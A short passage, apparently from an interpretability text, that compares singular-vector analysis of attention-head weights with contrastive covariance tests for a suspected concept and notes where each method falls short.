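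Singular vectors are the easiest way to start on an unfamiliar head, since they require only its weights and a few prompts. They are least reliable when the head uses many overlapping features, because one vector may mix several features and have no short label that fits. A researcher who already suspects that a head uses a particular concept can test this with contrastive covariances and measure how much of the attention score remains unexplained. This method can't reveal other concepts that the researcher didn't think to test.
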